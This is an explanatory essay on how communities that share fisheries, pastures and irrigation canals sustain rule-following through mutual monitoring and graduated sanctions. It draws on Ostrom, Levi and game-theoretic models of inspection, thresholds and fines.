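# Mutual monitoring and graduated sanctions as sources of quasi-voluntary compliance

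## What is quasi-voluntary compliance, and why do shared resources depend on it?

Quasi-voluntary compliance means choosing to follow a rule in the expectation that most others will follow it too and that violators will be punished if caught. The term comes from the study of taxation. Most people pay their taxes without an official coming to collect them, but they would pay less readily if they thought their neighbours were getting away with evasion. Researchers who study fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals adopted the idea because it fits what some villages have done for centuries. The villagers limit their own use of the resource with little help from the state. They watch one another (mutual monitoring), and they punish offenders lightly at first and more heavily if the offence is serious or repeated (graduated sanctions). States that sign a treaty and companies that develop AI face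 a similar difficulty when they promise restraint and no strong authority oversees them.

### The temptation to overuse

*Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, gives the standard account of shared resources. A common-pool resource, or commons, is a natural or man-made system so large that keeping people out of it is costly, though not impossible. Whatever one person takes from it is no longer available to the others, as when a boat catches a fish. A weather forecast is also hard to withhold from people who have not paid for it, but using it leaves no less for anyone else. A fishing ground lasts only as long as the average catch stays within the average rate at which the fish replace themselves. Ostrom called the people who draw on a commons "appropriators", or more plainly, users.

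Her smallest example of overuse has two herders and a meadow that can feed a limited number of animals. If each herder grazes half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many animals as they like, both earn nothing. If only one keeps to his half, he loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. A herder who overgrazes therefore earns 11 instead of 10 if his neighbour keeps to his half, and earns nothing instead of losing 1 if his neighbour overgrazes. Since each does better by overgrazing whatever the other does, both overgraze and earn nothing, when they could have earned 10 each.

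Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, who made the phrase "the tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968, concluded that the only solutions were private ownership or state control. Ostrom accepted the model for people who cannot talk, do not trust each other and have no power to change the rules, and she thought the collapse of the Pacific sardine fishery supported it. She objected to applying it to villagers who had dealt with one another all their lives.

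An outside authority could end the dilemma by fining every overgrazer 2 units. Overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour would then earn 9, less than the 10 for restraint, and overgrazing beside another overgrazer would earn −2, worse than the −1 for restraint, so both herders would hold back. This assumes that the authority knows how many animals the meadow can bear, sees every violation, never fines the innocent and costs nothing to run. If only the second assumption fails and the authority catches violators half the time, the fine costs an overgrazer 1 unit on average, which exactly cancels his gain from overgrazing. If it catches them less often than that, the dilemma returns.

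### Promises, and who enforces them

Suppose irrigators along a canal make their own rule to take water only in turn. They agree easily, because each can see that all of them gain if all of them wait, and each says yes partly to get the others to say yes. Keeping the agreement is harder in a dry week, when taking water out of turn may save a whole crop. Ostrom modeled this later choice by comparing the return from complying, C, with the return from breaking the rule, B. When B is larger, an irrigator has a reason to keep his promise only if he expects a penalty, S, big enough that C exceeds B − S. Everyone knows this when they promise, so the promise alone doesn't reassure anyone.

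So somebody has to watch and punish, but that work raises the original problem again. Punishing a neighbour takes time and loses goodwill, while the benefit goes to the whole group. The social theorist Jon Elster, whom Ostrom quoted, asked why a selfish worker should ostracise a colleague who refuses to join the union: "What's in it for him?" Leaving monitoring and punishment to others while enjoying the benefits is called second-order free riding. Paying people to punish does not obviously help, because the pay is itself a collective good that each person would rather leave others to fund.

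In *Contractual Compliance and the Federal Income Tax System*, the political scientist John Scholz (2003) used the example of a village that must defend itself against thieves to explain what a solution would require. The villagers can ostracise a man who will not stand guard, or refuse to trade with him. This works only if those who could punish him do better by punishing than by shirking. Scholz thought a small, close-knit group could meet this condition in theory, but that even villages found it hard in practice.

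Ostrom set out to explain how some groups had proposed, followed and policed their own rules for generations, even though these difficulties together seem to rule out self-government. Without monitoring, no promise is credible, and without credible promises, there is no point in proposing rules.

### Levi's taxpayers

Part of her answer came from the political scientist Margaret Levi, whose *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) compared how states raised money in settings as different as republican Rome and modern Australia. Levi calls tax payment voluntary because many people choose to pay when nobody is directly forcing them, but only quasi-voluntary "because the noncompliant are subject to coercion - if they are caught".

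Levi argued that taxpayers comply quasi-voluntarily when they are confident that rulers will keep their bargains and that other taxpayers will keep theirs. The first condition concerns what taxpayers get for their money, and the second concerns fairness among them, since nobody wants to be what Levi called a "sucker", someone who pays while others don't.

Earlier theorists of cooperation, including Robert Axelrod, had treated conditional cooperation as an alternative to coercion. They argued that people who meet often enough can keep one another cooperating, without police, by threatening to stop cooperating themselves. Levi argued that conditional cooperation depends partly on coercion, because much of the effect of punishing evaders is on everyone else. When an honest taxpayer hears that the authorities have caught an evader, the news reassures her rather than frightening her. She learns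 that she is not making up for people who refuse to pay, so she can keep paying without feeling like a fool.

Later research partly supports this. Bruno Frey and Benno Torgler, whose work the review chapter *Voluntary Tax Compliance* draws on, linked people's willingness to pay to knowing that the authorities collect from evaders. The same chapter covers a study by Sebastian Beer and colleagues of self-employed Americans after an audit. Those whom the auditors found to owe more reported 64 percent more income the following year. Those whom the auditors cleared reported 15 percent less, and 21 percent less after three years. They may have resented the audit or discovered how much an auditor misses. Levi's argument, however, depends on honest people seeing that others face inspection, which is different from being inspected themselves.

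Levi (2019) has since narrowed the claim. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, she distinguished three kinds of citizen. One who thinks the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate complies only under coercion. One who thinks it trustworthy complies if she believes it will make free riders comply too. One who also thinks it legitimate, meaning that it holds and uses power on grounds she accepts, complies without coercion and without any assurance about others. The taxpayer Levi described in 1988 is the second kind. How many people belong to each kind is unknown, and Levi called the difficulty of testing this by varying the conditions "overwhelming".

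### The group as its own enforcer

In Levi's theory the enforcer is normally a ruler, though nothing in the theory excludes others. In 1990 Ostrom applied it to groups that enforce their own rules, either directly or through guards answerable to them. Her long-lived cases were mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. In none of them was an outside authority present enough to enforce the rules from day to day. She reasoned that shared norms and the wish for a good reputation could not be the whole explanation either. If they had been enough, the users would not have spent effort on monitoring and penalties, and in every case they did.

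She summed up what the lasting institutions had in common in eight "design principles". Under the fourth, the monitors who actively audit the condition of the resource and the behavior of its users, whom she calls appropriators, "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators." Under the fifth, users who break operational rules, the everyday rules about who may take what and when, "are likely to be assessed graduated sanctions". The size of these sanctions depends on the seriousness and context of the offense, and they are imposed by other users, by officials accountable to the users, or by both. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a 2004 restatement, replaces "appropriators" with "users" and is slightly looser, since it requires monitors to be only "at least partially accountable" to them.

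Mutual monitoring and graduated sanctions also depend on clear boundaries around the resource and its membership, rules that suit local conditions, and users having a say in writing those rules, so that they can choose ones that are easy to enforce. Under these conditions, Ostrom argued, a user can safely make a contingent commitment to follow the group's rules "in all instances except dire emergencies", provided that the others affected make a similar commitment "and act accordingly". She summarized this as "I will if you will". Levi's first condition, that the ruler keeps the bargain, changes because there is no ruler. Instead, the rules must bring the users a larger joint gain. Levi's second condition, that the others comply, still applies.

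The commitment to follow the rules allows exceptions in emergencies. During the depression of the 1930s, almost all the villagers of Yamanaka, Japan, were sneaking into the commons at night to cut trees above the permitted size, and almost all of them knew that the others were doing it. The forest survived, which suggests that a violation does not always end cooperation. Margaret McKean, the political scientist whose study Ostrom used, found that the villagers stole only out of desperation and tried to limit themselves, while inspectors who saw them kept quiet, confident that the trouble would pass. Communities cannot be this lenient in every emergency. During a drought in the village of Shiwa, a single breach of the dikes could do great harm, and even the guards were strongly tempted, so all the adult men patrolled together every night.

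Ostrom called her list of principles "still quite speculative" and would not yet claim that any of them was necessary. She was right to be cautious, since she had chosen these cases because they had lasted and had inferred the users' reasoning from what they did.

### One group, two outcomes

If everyone's compliance depends on everyone else's, the same group can end up either keeping a rule or ignoring it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain how. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must do something before he will do it too. Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the riot spreads to all 100. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead,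 the riot would stop at one rioter, though the two crowds are almost identical.

The same arithmetic applies to a commons. In this invented example, each of 100 users sees how many kept the rule last season, then decides whether to keep it this season. The last column shows the thresholds after the group introduces a penalty.

| Users | Keep the rule if at least this many did last season | The same, with a penalty |
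|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (always keep it) | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 40 | 60 | 45 |
| 10 | 70 | 55 |
| 5 | never keep it | never keep it |

Without the penalty, if 60 users kept the rule last season, 85 keep it this season and 95 the next, and the count stays at 95. If 59 kept it, the count falls to 45, then 15, then 5, and stays there. A difference of one user at the start therefore leads to either near-full compliance or almost none. In Granovetter's notation, r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share complying in season t and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Compliance stops changing when F(r) = r, which here happens at 5 percent or 95 percent.

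Monitoring works by correcting what users believe about how many others comply. Suppose 95 users kept the rule, but a rumour puts the number at 55. Only 45 comply next season, close to the rumoured figure, and compliance keeps falling. A monitor who has walked the canal and can report the true figure prevents this decline without changing anyone's threshold. Accurate reports cannot help a group that is already below the tipping point, however. If the true figure is 55, reporting it leads to the same collapse.

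Penalties reduce what a user gains by cheating, so keeping the rule becomes worthwhile even when fewer others keep it. In the last column, the penalty lowers every conditional user's threshold by 15. A group in which 55 kept the rule now recovers to 95 in a single season, and compliance collapses only if fewer than 35 kept it.

Monitoring and sanctions depend on each other. A penalty changes nobody's payoff unless someone notices the offence, and a penalty that others hear about also shows them that someone is watching. In Ostrom's account, a user who breaks the rules several times without being discovered concludes that the monitoring is poor and probably isn't deterring others either, so he breaks them more often. As the resource deteriorates, others begin to do the same, and compliance keeps falling unless the group increases its monitoring.

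## Why do the users of a commons watch one another?

More monitoring requires someone to give up an evening to walk the canal, so Elster's question about why a worker would bother to ostracise a colleague applies to monitors too. Users in Ostrom's long-lasting cases did monitor, so she reasoned that theorists who expected nobody to bother had misjudged the effort involved or the benefit to the monitor. She concluded that they had often misjudged both, and that both depended heavily on the rules the users had written.

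### Rules that make watching cheap

Ostrom's clearest example is a canal where farmers take the water in turns. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep his gate open a little longer, and the next farmer, already waiting nearby, would like to open hers early. Each one's presence stops the other from doing so. They monitor each other as a by-product of coming for water.

Rotation also makes water theft easier to notice. When everyone draws at will, an hour's stolen water slightly lowers the level for everybody downstream, and perhaps nobody notices. Under a rotation, the same hour comes out of one farmer's turn, and she is there to see it. The zanjeras, farmer-run irrigation associations in the Philippines, let members irrigate whenever they like while water is plentiful and rotate only when it runs short, which is also when stealing becomes worthwhile.

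Fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, drew lots for named fishing sites. Each day every boat moved on to the next site, so everyone had turns at the best ones. A fisher who found another boat on his site knew at once that its owner had cheated, and he had his own catch to protect. Ostrom pointed out that the people who could easily see a cheat were the ones who most wanted to stop him at that time and place.

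Even when monitoring is a burden, the users who benefit from it still do it. In very dry periods the upstream zanjeras let a downstream one have the whole flow for several nights. The downstream members go upstream, close the other outlets and guard them until morning. They lose sleep, but their own fields would go dry if someone reopened an outlet.

Other rules reduce how much there is to check. Each share of zanjera land carries a duty to work on the dam and canals, and when a founder's three sons inherit a share, each owes a third of the work. Some zanjeras avoid tracking these fractions by making one person answerable for the whole share and leaving that person to deal with the relatives. Work days are also easy to monitor, since everyone who turns up can see who hasn't. In the federation of nine zanjeras that Ostrom described, members attended on average about 94 percent of the 39 days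 they owed. The threat of losing land may explain this better than visibility does, since land was scarce in the area and zanjera by-laws usually allowed the group to expel a member and confiscate the land.

Rules differ in how hard they are to monitor, and users who write their own can learn from experience which ones they are able to enforce. The Spanish irrigation systems of Murcia and Orihuela, for example, limit how long a farmer may keep his gate open, which a neighbour can check far more easily than the volume of water that went through. Analysts who assume an outside enforcer that sees everything without effort have no reason to ask how a rule affects monitoring, and Ostrom thought this was a serious omission.

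### What the watcher gains

Watching can also bring personal rewards. A villager who catches an offender gains standing as a protector of the commons, while the offender loses standing. Where watching is a job, it may carry a bonus. Guards in the Spanish huertas, the irrigated plains around cities such as Valencia, keep part of the fines, and the detectives who patrol Japanese village commons keep the sake they collect from offenders. Ostrom inferred the effect of these rewards from their presence in institutions that have lasted. She did not compare villages where detectives keep the sake with villages where they hand it in, so it is unclear how much harder the bonus makes them work.

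All of these rewards depend on catching someone. Ostrom's most original point was that watchers also learn whether others are complying, which is useful even when they catch nobody. Earlier theorists had assumed that a watcher who found no one breaking the rules, and so earned no fine or sake, had wasted her time. But a user who has promised to keep the rules as long as most others do needs to know whether they do. Theories of conditional cooperation usually supposed that everybody already knew what everybody else had done in the last round, whereas in a real valley somebody has to go and look. A farmer who walks the canal and finds every gate as it should be learns that nobody is taking advantage of her and that she can safely go on complying.

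It is harder to say how much a user gains by checking on others herself. Ostrom also expected a guard or a user who discovers an offence to tell everyone, and if news travels that well, a farmer can stay at home and wait to hear it. She gains by checking in person only if gossip is slow or unreliable. The gain also shrinks as trust grows, because a farmer who is already sure of her neighbours learns little from another check. So this motive should produce occasional checks, more of them when people have doubts, and Ostrom claimed only that users would monitor "at least from time to time".

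### A game between two irrigators

In 1991 Ostrom and the theoretical biologist Franz Weissing published a model of irrigators who enforce a rotation without guards. McGinnis (2014), in *Reflections on Fifty Papers from the Ostrom Workshop*, counts it among several papers that show the influence of the game theorist Reinhard Selten. In the model, one farmer, the turn-taker, decides whether to take more water than the rules allow, and the farmers waiting for their turns decide whether to watch him. A simpler version with only one farmer waiting, which game theorists call an inspection game, is enough to show how watching and stealing depend on each other.

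If the turn-taker steals and nobody sees him, he gains g. If the next in line sees him, he loses p. Watching lowers her payoff by c, and catching a theft raises it by b, which includes the water she gets back and any reward. In each cell below, his payoff comes first and hers second.

| | She watches | She does not watch |
|---|---|---|
| He steals | −p, b − c | g, 0 |
| He keeps to his share | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

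Suppose b is larger than c, so catching a thief is worth the trouble. No fixed pair of choices is then stable. If she always watches, he never steals, so she has no reason to keep watching. If she never watches, he always steals, so she has a reason to start. In the only equilibrium, she watches some of the time and he steals some of the time. Neither has to choose at random, because over a long season the equilibrium is the share of turns with a theft and the share with somebody watching.

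Let w be the probability that she watches. Stealing gives him g with probability 1 − w and costs him p with probability w. He is willing to do either only if the two balance:

(1 − w)g − wp = 0, so w = g/(g + p).

Let s be the probability that he steals. Watching gives her b with probability s and always costs her c. She is willing to do either only if

sb − c = 0, so s = c/b.

The amount of stealing therefore depends on her gains and losses, and the amount of watching depends on his. If she loses 1 by watching and gains 10 by catching a thief, he steals in 10 percent of his turns. If the farmers redesign the rotation so that she loses only 0.2 by watching, theft falls to 2 percent. If she loses nothing by watching, because she is standing there anyway, she can watch every time, and theft can disappear.

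A heavier penalty, by contrast, makes her watch less and leaves him stealing as often as before. Let g be 10. With p at 10, she watches half the time, and with p at 90, only 10 percent of the time. The heavier penalty does deter him at first, because if she kept watching half the time, he would lose 40 on average by stealing. But once he stopped, she would have nothing to catch, so she would watch less, until stealing was worthwhile again. As a result, the number of turns with an unnoticed theft rises from 5 in every 100 to 9.

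In the formulas, two kinds of reward that Ostrom listed together have different effects. A share of the fine raises b. If the 10 that she gains from a catch is all recovered water, adding a reward of another 10 cuts theft from 10 percent to 5. A reward for catching thieves can't bring theft to zero, because a watcher who depends on it stops watching when there are no thieves. She learns how others behave every time she watches, so that knowledge works like a reduction in c. If it is worth 0.5 to her, theft also falls to 5 percent, and if it is worth 1 or more, she watches every time and he stops stealing. The knowledge is worth less once she trusts him, though, so theft may return.

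In this model, guilt reduces watching but not stealing, unless it cancels the whole gain from stealing. Suppose guilt halves the turn-taker's gain, from 10 to 5. With p at 10, she now watches a third of the time instead of half, and he steals as often as before. This fits the view of norms that McGinnis drew from work by Sue Crawford and Ostrom, in which people who have absorbed their community's norms feel a cost when they break them, but that cost is rarely enough to prevent rule-breaking altogether.

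### What the game assumes

This version assumes that the farmers consider only the present turn, that a watcher always sees a theft, that nobody accuses the innocent, and that punishing the thief adds no burden for her. It also assumes that the turn-taker must choose without knowing whether she is watching. On a real canal he can often see whether she is at the gate, and he steals only if she is absent. Her presence then protects her turn even though she never catches him, and she has reason to come whenever the water she would lose is worth more than the trouble of coming. The rotations that Ostrom admired are closer to this case than to the game with hidden watching, which may be why she found so little theft in them.

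Something similar happens if the next in line can commit herself in advance to a watching rate and he believes her. With g and p both at 10, she needs to watch only slightly more than half the time for stealing to lose him money on average, so he stops altogether. This costs her about 0.5 a turn, compared with 1 a turn for watching and lost water together without the commitment. Heavy penalties become useful again, because with p at 90 she needs to watch only slightly more than one turn in ten, at a cost of about 0.1. The commitment is hard to keep because every further watch looks pointless after a month without a theft, but if she watches less, he will find out sooner or later.

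A group can commit to keeping watch more easily than one farmer can. It can write watch duty into its rules and fine those who miss it, or pay someone to make fixed rounds. The commitment was particularly strong among the men of Shiwa, who patrolled their dikes together through the drought, because each man could see both the dikes and the other men, and his neighbours would notice if he stayed home.

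### When neighbours make poor monitors

The argument so far depends on b being larger than c, and it often isn't. Suppose that a theft costs the group 10, as before, but that the loss falls equally on 20 farmers. Each loses 0.5 and watching still costs 1, so nobody watches and the turn-taker steals every time. Elster's objection is correct in this case. Forests are more exposed to this problem than canals with a rotation, because a tree cut at night leaves no particular villager short. The mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan reduced the problem somewhat by organising work in teams, so that people saw one another's conduct while they worked.

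Some violations are hard to see even for someone watching for them. A farmer who watches a gate in the dark may still not know how much water passed through it. If she misses half the thefts that happen in front of her, watching is worth half as much to her and theft doubles to 20 percent.

Watchers can also collude with the people they watch. Suppose a guard keeps a third of a fine of 90. Reporting a thief earns the guard 30 and costs the thief 90, so any bribe between 30 and 90 leaves both better off than a report does. Doubling the fine makes this worse because it widens the range of possible bribes to between 60 and 180. Neighbours are harder to bribe when the stolen water is their own, but two farmers who let each other overrun their turns can pass the shortage on to whoever is last in the rotation. Watchers who don't report a violation aren't always corrupt, but an outsider at Yamanaka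 would have had trouble telling the inspectors' leniency from collusion. Perhaps only people who knew the village could have judged it.

A farmer may also be afraid to report a neighbour because she needs his help at harvest, owes him money or rents land from him. If she would lose 10 to reprisals, that cancels her gain of 10 from the catch and she has no reason to look. Accusing a neighbour is riskier in a close community, even though such communities are supposed to be good at monitoring because reputation matters so much in them. The users in Ostrom's lasting cases did not differ greatly in wealth, ethnicity or other respects that might have divided them, so few farmers faced a neighbour too powerful to report. Mutual monitoring probably works less well where one family owns most of the land.

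### Hiring guards

When losses are spread thinly across a group, the group can still gain by paying one person to watch. In the example with 20 farmers, a watch costs 1 and a theft costs the group 10. Split 20 ways, the watch costs each farmer 0.05. Someone has to make all 20 pay, which is the second-order problem again, but it is milder because a treasurer can see from a list who has not paid. In the Spanish huertas, the farmers' water fees pay for guards and maintenance, and those who receive the most water pay the most.

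A good monitor, whether a guard or a neighbour, must be able to watch with little effort, have a motive to do it, and be accountable to the people whom the rule protects. The next farmer in a rotation meets all three conditions without anyone having to arrange it. A guard who is out on the canal all day can watch with little effort, but on a flat wage he gains nothing from catching anyone. A share of the fines gives him a motive, but it also makes his income depend on other people's offences. An inspector from a distant ministry may meet none of the conditions, since he has to travel, loses nothing when the canal runs dry, and keeps his post whatever the farmers think of him.

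Accountability is the test that guards most easily fail, and Elinor Ostrom's fourth design principle requires it. McGinnis described the general problem using an argument that her husband, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, took from the economist John R. Commons. If a rule says an official must do something, somebody else, either another official or the citizens at large, must have a duty to check that he does it. In the long-lived commons, the users had that duty and could easily dismiss a guard who slacked. They also kept watching one another, so a guard's failure did not set off a general collapse.

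Farmers who won't take the trouble to watch their neighbours may still watch a guard, partly because there is only one of him. A farmer who gets less water than he is due can also tell, without patrolling, that the guard has failed. Complaining about a hired guard is less risky than accusing the family next door. The users still have to agree to dismiss him, though, which is harder if he has been lenient with half of them.

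Theory gives some support to hiring guards. *Guards vs Vigilantes* (Breen and Tavoni, 2020) compares a commons whose users punish over-exploiters themselves with one whose guards do the punishing and collect a tax from users. The model uses replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more spread and those that earn less die out. Guards could keep overuse at zero under a wider range of conditions than users could. This is probably because users who restrain themselves but leave the punishing to others do slightly better than those who also punish, so punishers tend to disappear, whereas everyone pays the tax.

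However, *Guards vs Vigilantes* shows in a model that guards can also stabilise a state in which every user takes too much and is punished for it, because the punishment is too weak to change anyone's behaviour. The users treat the fine as a cost of farming, and the guards keep their jobs while the resource declines. Real farmers might dismiss such guards, but only if enough of them would rather have the rule enforced than keep paying to break it.

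## Why is the first penalty small?

Long-lasting commons begin with weak punishment, which seems odd if weak punishment can lead users to treat fines as a cost of farming. Ostrom called the first penalties in her cases surprisingly low. Some of these communities could banish offenders but chose to start with lighter penalties.

### What a small fine achieves

Ostrom's explanation starts from the point that many offenders normally keep the rules. A farmer whose crop is dying may take water out of turn once in ten years. Others break a rule by accident. Suppose each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canals. One family forgets the date, another's only able-bodied worker is ill, and a third sends a child, believing this meets the requirement. Ostrom expected that if such people had no acceptable way to make up for a lapse, they would come to see the rules as unfair, and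 fewer people would follow them.

Catching an offender does much to secure compliance, whatever the size of the fine. It stops the theft, and the group may get the wood or water back. It also shows the offender that others who try the same thing will probably be caught, so he has more reason to believe that they comply. Because everyone hears about it, his reputation depends on how he behaves afterwards. A small fine is enough to remind him that the rule matters, while a large one may leave someone in unusual trouble resentful and less willing to comply. The neighbour who sets the fine also has a reason to be lenient, since he may be in the same trouble next year and want leniency himself.

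Some evidence for resentment comes from environmental law, where *Certainty of Punishment* cites studies in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance among regulated firms. Farmers judging their neighbours may provoke less resentment than officials do, or more, since they have to go on living beside the person they fined.

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's chapter *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* describes the unusually detailed scale of penalties in the Japanese villages that McKean studied. The detectives who patrolled the commons first confiscated what the offender had taken, along with his tools and horse. To recover the tools and horse, he had to pay a fine and apologise to the detectives. If the offence was serious or the apology unsatisfactory, the head of his household or the temple priest apologised for him and offered a larger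 fine. After that the village could ostracise him, cutting off social contact first and economic dealings later, until only help with funerals and fires remained. Villagers might make him wear a bright red belt or odd socks to remind everyone to shun him, and as a last step they could banish him.

A small fine can backfire if people treat it as a price. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a small fine for lateness. An offender in a Japanese village would have found it harder to think of his fine as a price, because he also had to apologise, the special words for the sake he handed over expressed humility, and he knew that worse penalties came next. Forest councils in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, often excused even repeat offenders from their fines if they apologised in writing or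 in public, because the apology strengthened the council's authority.

Not every village made the first penalty small. In Kottapalle, in southern India, the owner of an animal caught straying at night paid a fine of about a day's wage for field work, and fines for water offences were much higher.

### Rare, heavy fines

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker made the classic argument for large penalties. Someone tempted to break a rule compares his gain with the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection times the fine. If the stolen water is worth 10, a fine of 20 with a one-in-two chance of detection cancels the gain, and so does a fine of 1,000 with a one-in-100 chance. Detection uses guards' time, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. A group can therefore save guards' time by catching few offenders and fining them heavily.

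A rare but very large fine can deter offenders if they know the odds and weigh a small chance of a huge loss at its average value. They must also be able to pay, and few farmers could pay a fine of 100 times the value of the water. People may also respond more to the chance of a penalty than to its size. The American Technion Society reports experiments in which frequent mild penalties cut violations more than rare severe ones.

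Mistakes further weaken the argument for a heavy first penalty. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, showed that if enforcers make errors and people can leave the regulated activity, a greater expected penalty doesn't necessarily increase compliance. One reason is that careful people may leave. In a commons, a farmer who follows the rules but might be ruined by a mistaken fine may prefer to give up his water rights. A heavy fine also makes false accusation more tempting. According to the FAO chapter, a villager may falsely accuse a rival out of revenge or to claim the payment.

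More basically, Becker's scheme of heavy fines and rare detection does little to reassure people whose compliance depends on that of others. If the chance of detection is one in 100, 99 thefts in every 100 go unpunished, and the neighbours see the water level fall. A heavy fine may deter the thief, but honest users rarely see anyone pay it. Frequent detection is valuable to them apart from its deterrent effect, and Becker's scheme reduces it to save on enforcement.

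### Ending cooperation at the first breach

Game theorists have studied another deterrent, the trigger strategy, which needs no fines. Each user follows the rules until he sees someone break them, then stops following them for good. Everyone knows that one theft will end cooperation, so nobody steals. The threat's severity seems harmless because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

The FAO chapter points out that this reasoning fails once people make mistakes. Suppose a commons has 50 users and each slips, by accident or under pressure, in 1 percent of seasons. The chance that nobody slips in a given season is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so somebody slips in about 40 percent of seasons and cooperation lasts about 2.5 seasons on average. For it to last 50 seasons on average, each user could slip only about once in 2,500 seasons.

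The users could be more tolerant and abandon the rules only if four or more people broke them in the same season. With the same rate of accidents, that would happen in about 0.16 percent of seasons, and cooperation would last more than 600 seasons on average. But up to three users could then steal deliberately every season without consequence.

Trigger strategies also punish people who followed the rules. If one herder overgrazes and the other 49 retaliate by overgrazing too, they ruin their own pasture to punish him. In the standard repeated game, a player can only cooperate or defect, so no one can question, warn or mildly threaten an offender. A fine on the offender alone lets everyone else keep cooperating.

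Ostrom wrote that trigger strategies did not describe behaviour in her cases, or in any others she had read about or observed. Users accepted some rule-breaking before they stopped complying themselves, and how much they accepted depended on the place and on economic conditions.

### What a second breach reveals

Ostrom thought the real threat came from people who broke the rules repeatedly, and she expected monitors to raise the penalty for them. A simple example supports her view. Suppose a commons has 1,000 users, of whom 50 are habitual violators who break the rule in half of all seasons. The other 950 slip in 2 percent of seasons. In an average season, 25 habitual violators and 19 other users break the rule, so about 57 percent of offenders are habitual. If the village banished everyone at the first breach, it would lose 19 well-meaning users along with the 25 habitual violators.

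A second breach distinguishes habitual violators from other users much better than the first does. On average, 12.5 habitual violators and 0.38 other users break the rule in two successive seasons, so the chance that such an offender is habitual is about 97 percent. A season without a breach makes it less likely that a user is a habitual violator, since habitual violators avoid a breach in only half of their seasons.

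| The user's record | Chance that he is a habitual violator |
|---|---|
| Nothing known | 5% |
| One breach | 57% |
| One breach, then one clean season | 40% |
| One breach, then five clean seasons | 4% |
| Breaches in two successive seasons | 97% |

After five clean seasons, an offender is about as trustworthy as a user with no known record, so the village has good reason to forget the breach.

These figures assume that ordinary users rarely break the rule. In hard times, when they might break it in 10 percent of seasons, one breach would raise the chance that the offender is habitual to only 21 percent, and two would raise it to 57 percent. The figures also assume that habitual violators behave the same whatever the penalties. A thief who knew that the village disregarded a breach after five clean seasons could steal once every six years and pay the small fine each time. Escalating penalties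 would limit him to that rate but not stop him.

### Fines that fit the offence

Graduated sanctions also rise with the seriousness of an offence, even a first one. Iwasa and Lee (2013) modelled this kind of graduation in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* and found that fines that grow with the offence can maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs when people differ from one another.

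An invented example shows why differences between users can matter. Each stolen load of wood does 4 units of harm to the other villagers. Most users value a first stolen load at 3 units and a second at 1, so the village is best off if they take none. One user who has run out of fuel values the first load at 10 and the second at 2, so the village is best off if she takes exactly one. Fines go into a common fund, so they don't make the village as a whole poorer.

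With a flat fine of 5 for any theft, the ordinary users take nothing, since two loads are worth only 4 to them. The user without fuel takes both loads, because the second adds nothing to her fine. The village gains 12 and loses 8, for a net gain of 4. With a flat fine of 13, nobody takes anything and the net gain is zero. With a fine of 4 per load, she takes one load and the net gain is 6, the best possible result. If everyone were an ordinary user, a flat fine of 5 would work as well as a fine per load, because nobody would steal under either.

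Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, noted two limits of Iwasa and Lee's model. It is static, so it does not show how strategies spread or die out as people learn from one another, and it assumes that punishing is free, which leaves out second-order free riding.

Couto and colleagues modeled groups whose members must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Some members also pay a tax to fund an institution that fines free riders, and people tend to copy whoever is doing better. The fine and the tax rise with the number of free riders. When the risk of the loss was low, more than three times as many groups met the target as under a fixed fine and tax. Rising fines alone increased contributions but did little to increase the number of people willing to fund the institution. The tax also had to rise and fall with the number of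 free riders, so that supporting the institution cost little when there was nobody to punish.

In that model the fine is heaviest when most people are breaking the rule, the opposite of what the inspectors did at Yamanaka. Other models also give mixed support to graduation. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) found in *Strict or Graduated Punishment* that graduated punishment produced more cooperation when players met at random, but strict punishment did better when they interacted with their neighbours, as farmers on a canal do. Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) found in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* that graduated sanctions emerged in their simulation only under certain assumptions about how people make decisions. Models like these can show that rising penalties are sometimes the best choice, but the result depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions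 about how people learn and whom they meet.

### Watching known offenders more closely

A group can also respond to an offence by inspecting the offender more often. The economist Winston Harrington developed this idea in 1988 to explain a puzzle in American pollution control, which Heyes and Rickman (1999) summarised in *Regulatory Dealing*. Firms complied a significant part of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed and the penalties a violator could expect were small compared with the cost of complying.

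In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict one. A firm in the lenient group moves to the strict group if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and it can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

Suppose that complying costs a firm 10 a year. Inspectors visit firms in the lenient group one year in ten and fine nobody. They visit firms in the strict group one year in two and fine violators 12. A firm that always violates ends up in the strict group and pays an average of 6 a year in fines. A firm that violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one spends an average of ten years in the first and two in the second, so it pays 20 every 12 years, or about 1.7 a year. The firm therefore complies in the strict group, even though complying costs 10 a year and violating would cost only 6, because passing an inspection returns it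 to an average of ten years of light inspection. It would do so at any compliance cost up to 36 a year. Economists call this effect enforcement leverage.

Leniency has a drawback in the same example, where the firm breaks the rule in ten years out of 12 because the first offence carries no penalty. The regulator can increase compliance by inspecting the lenient group more often, but then it saves less on inspections.

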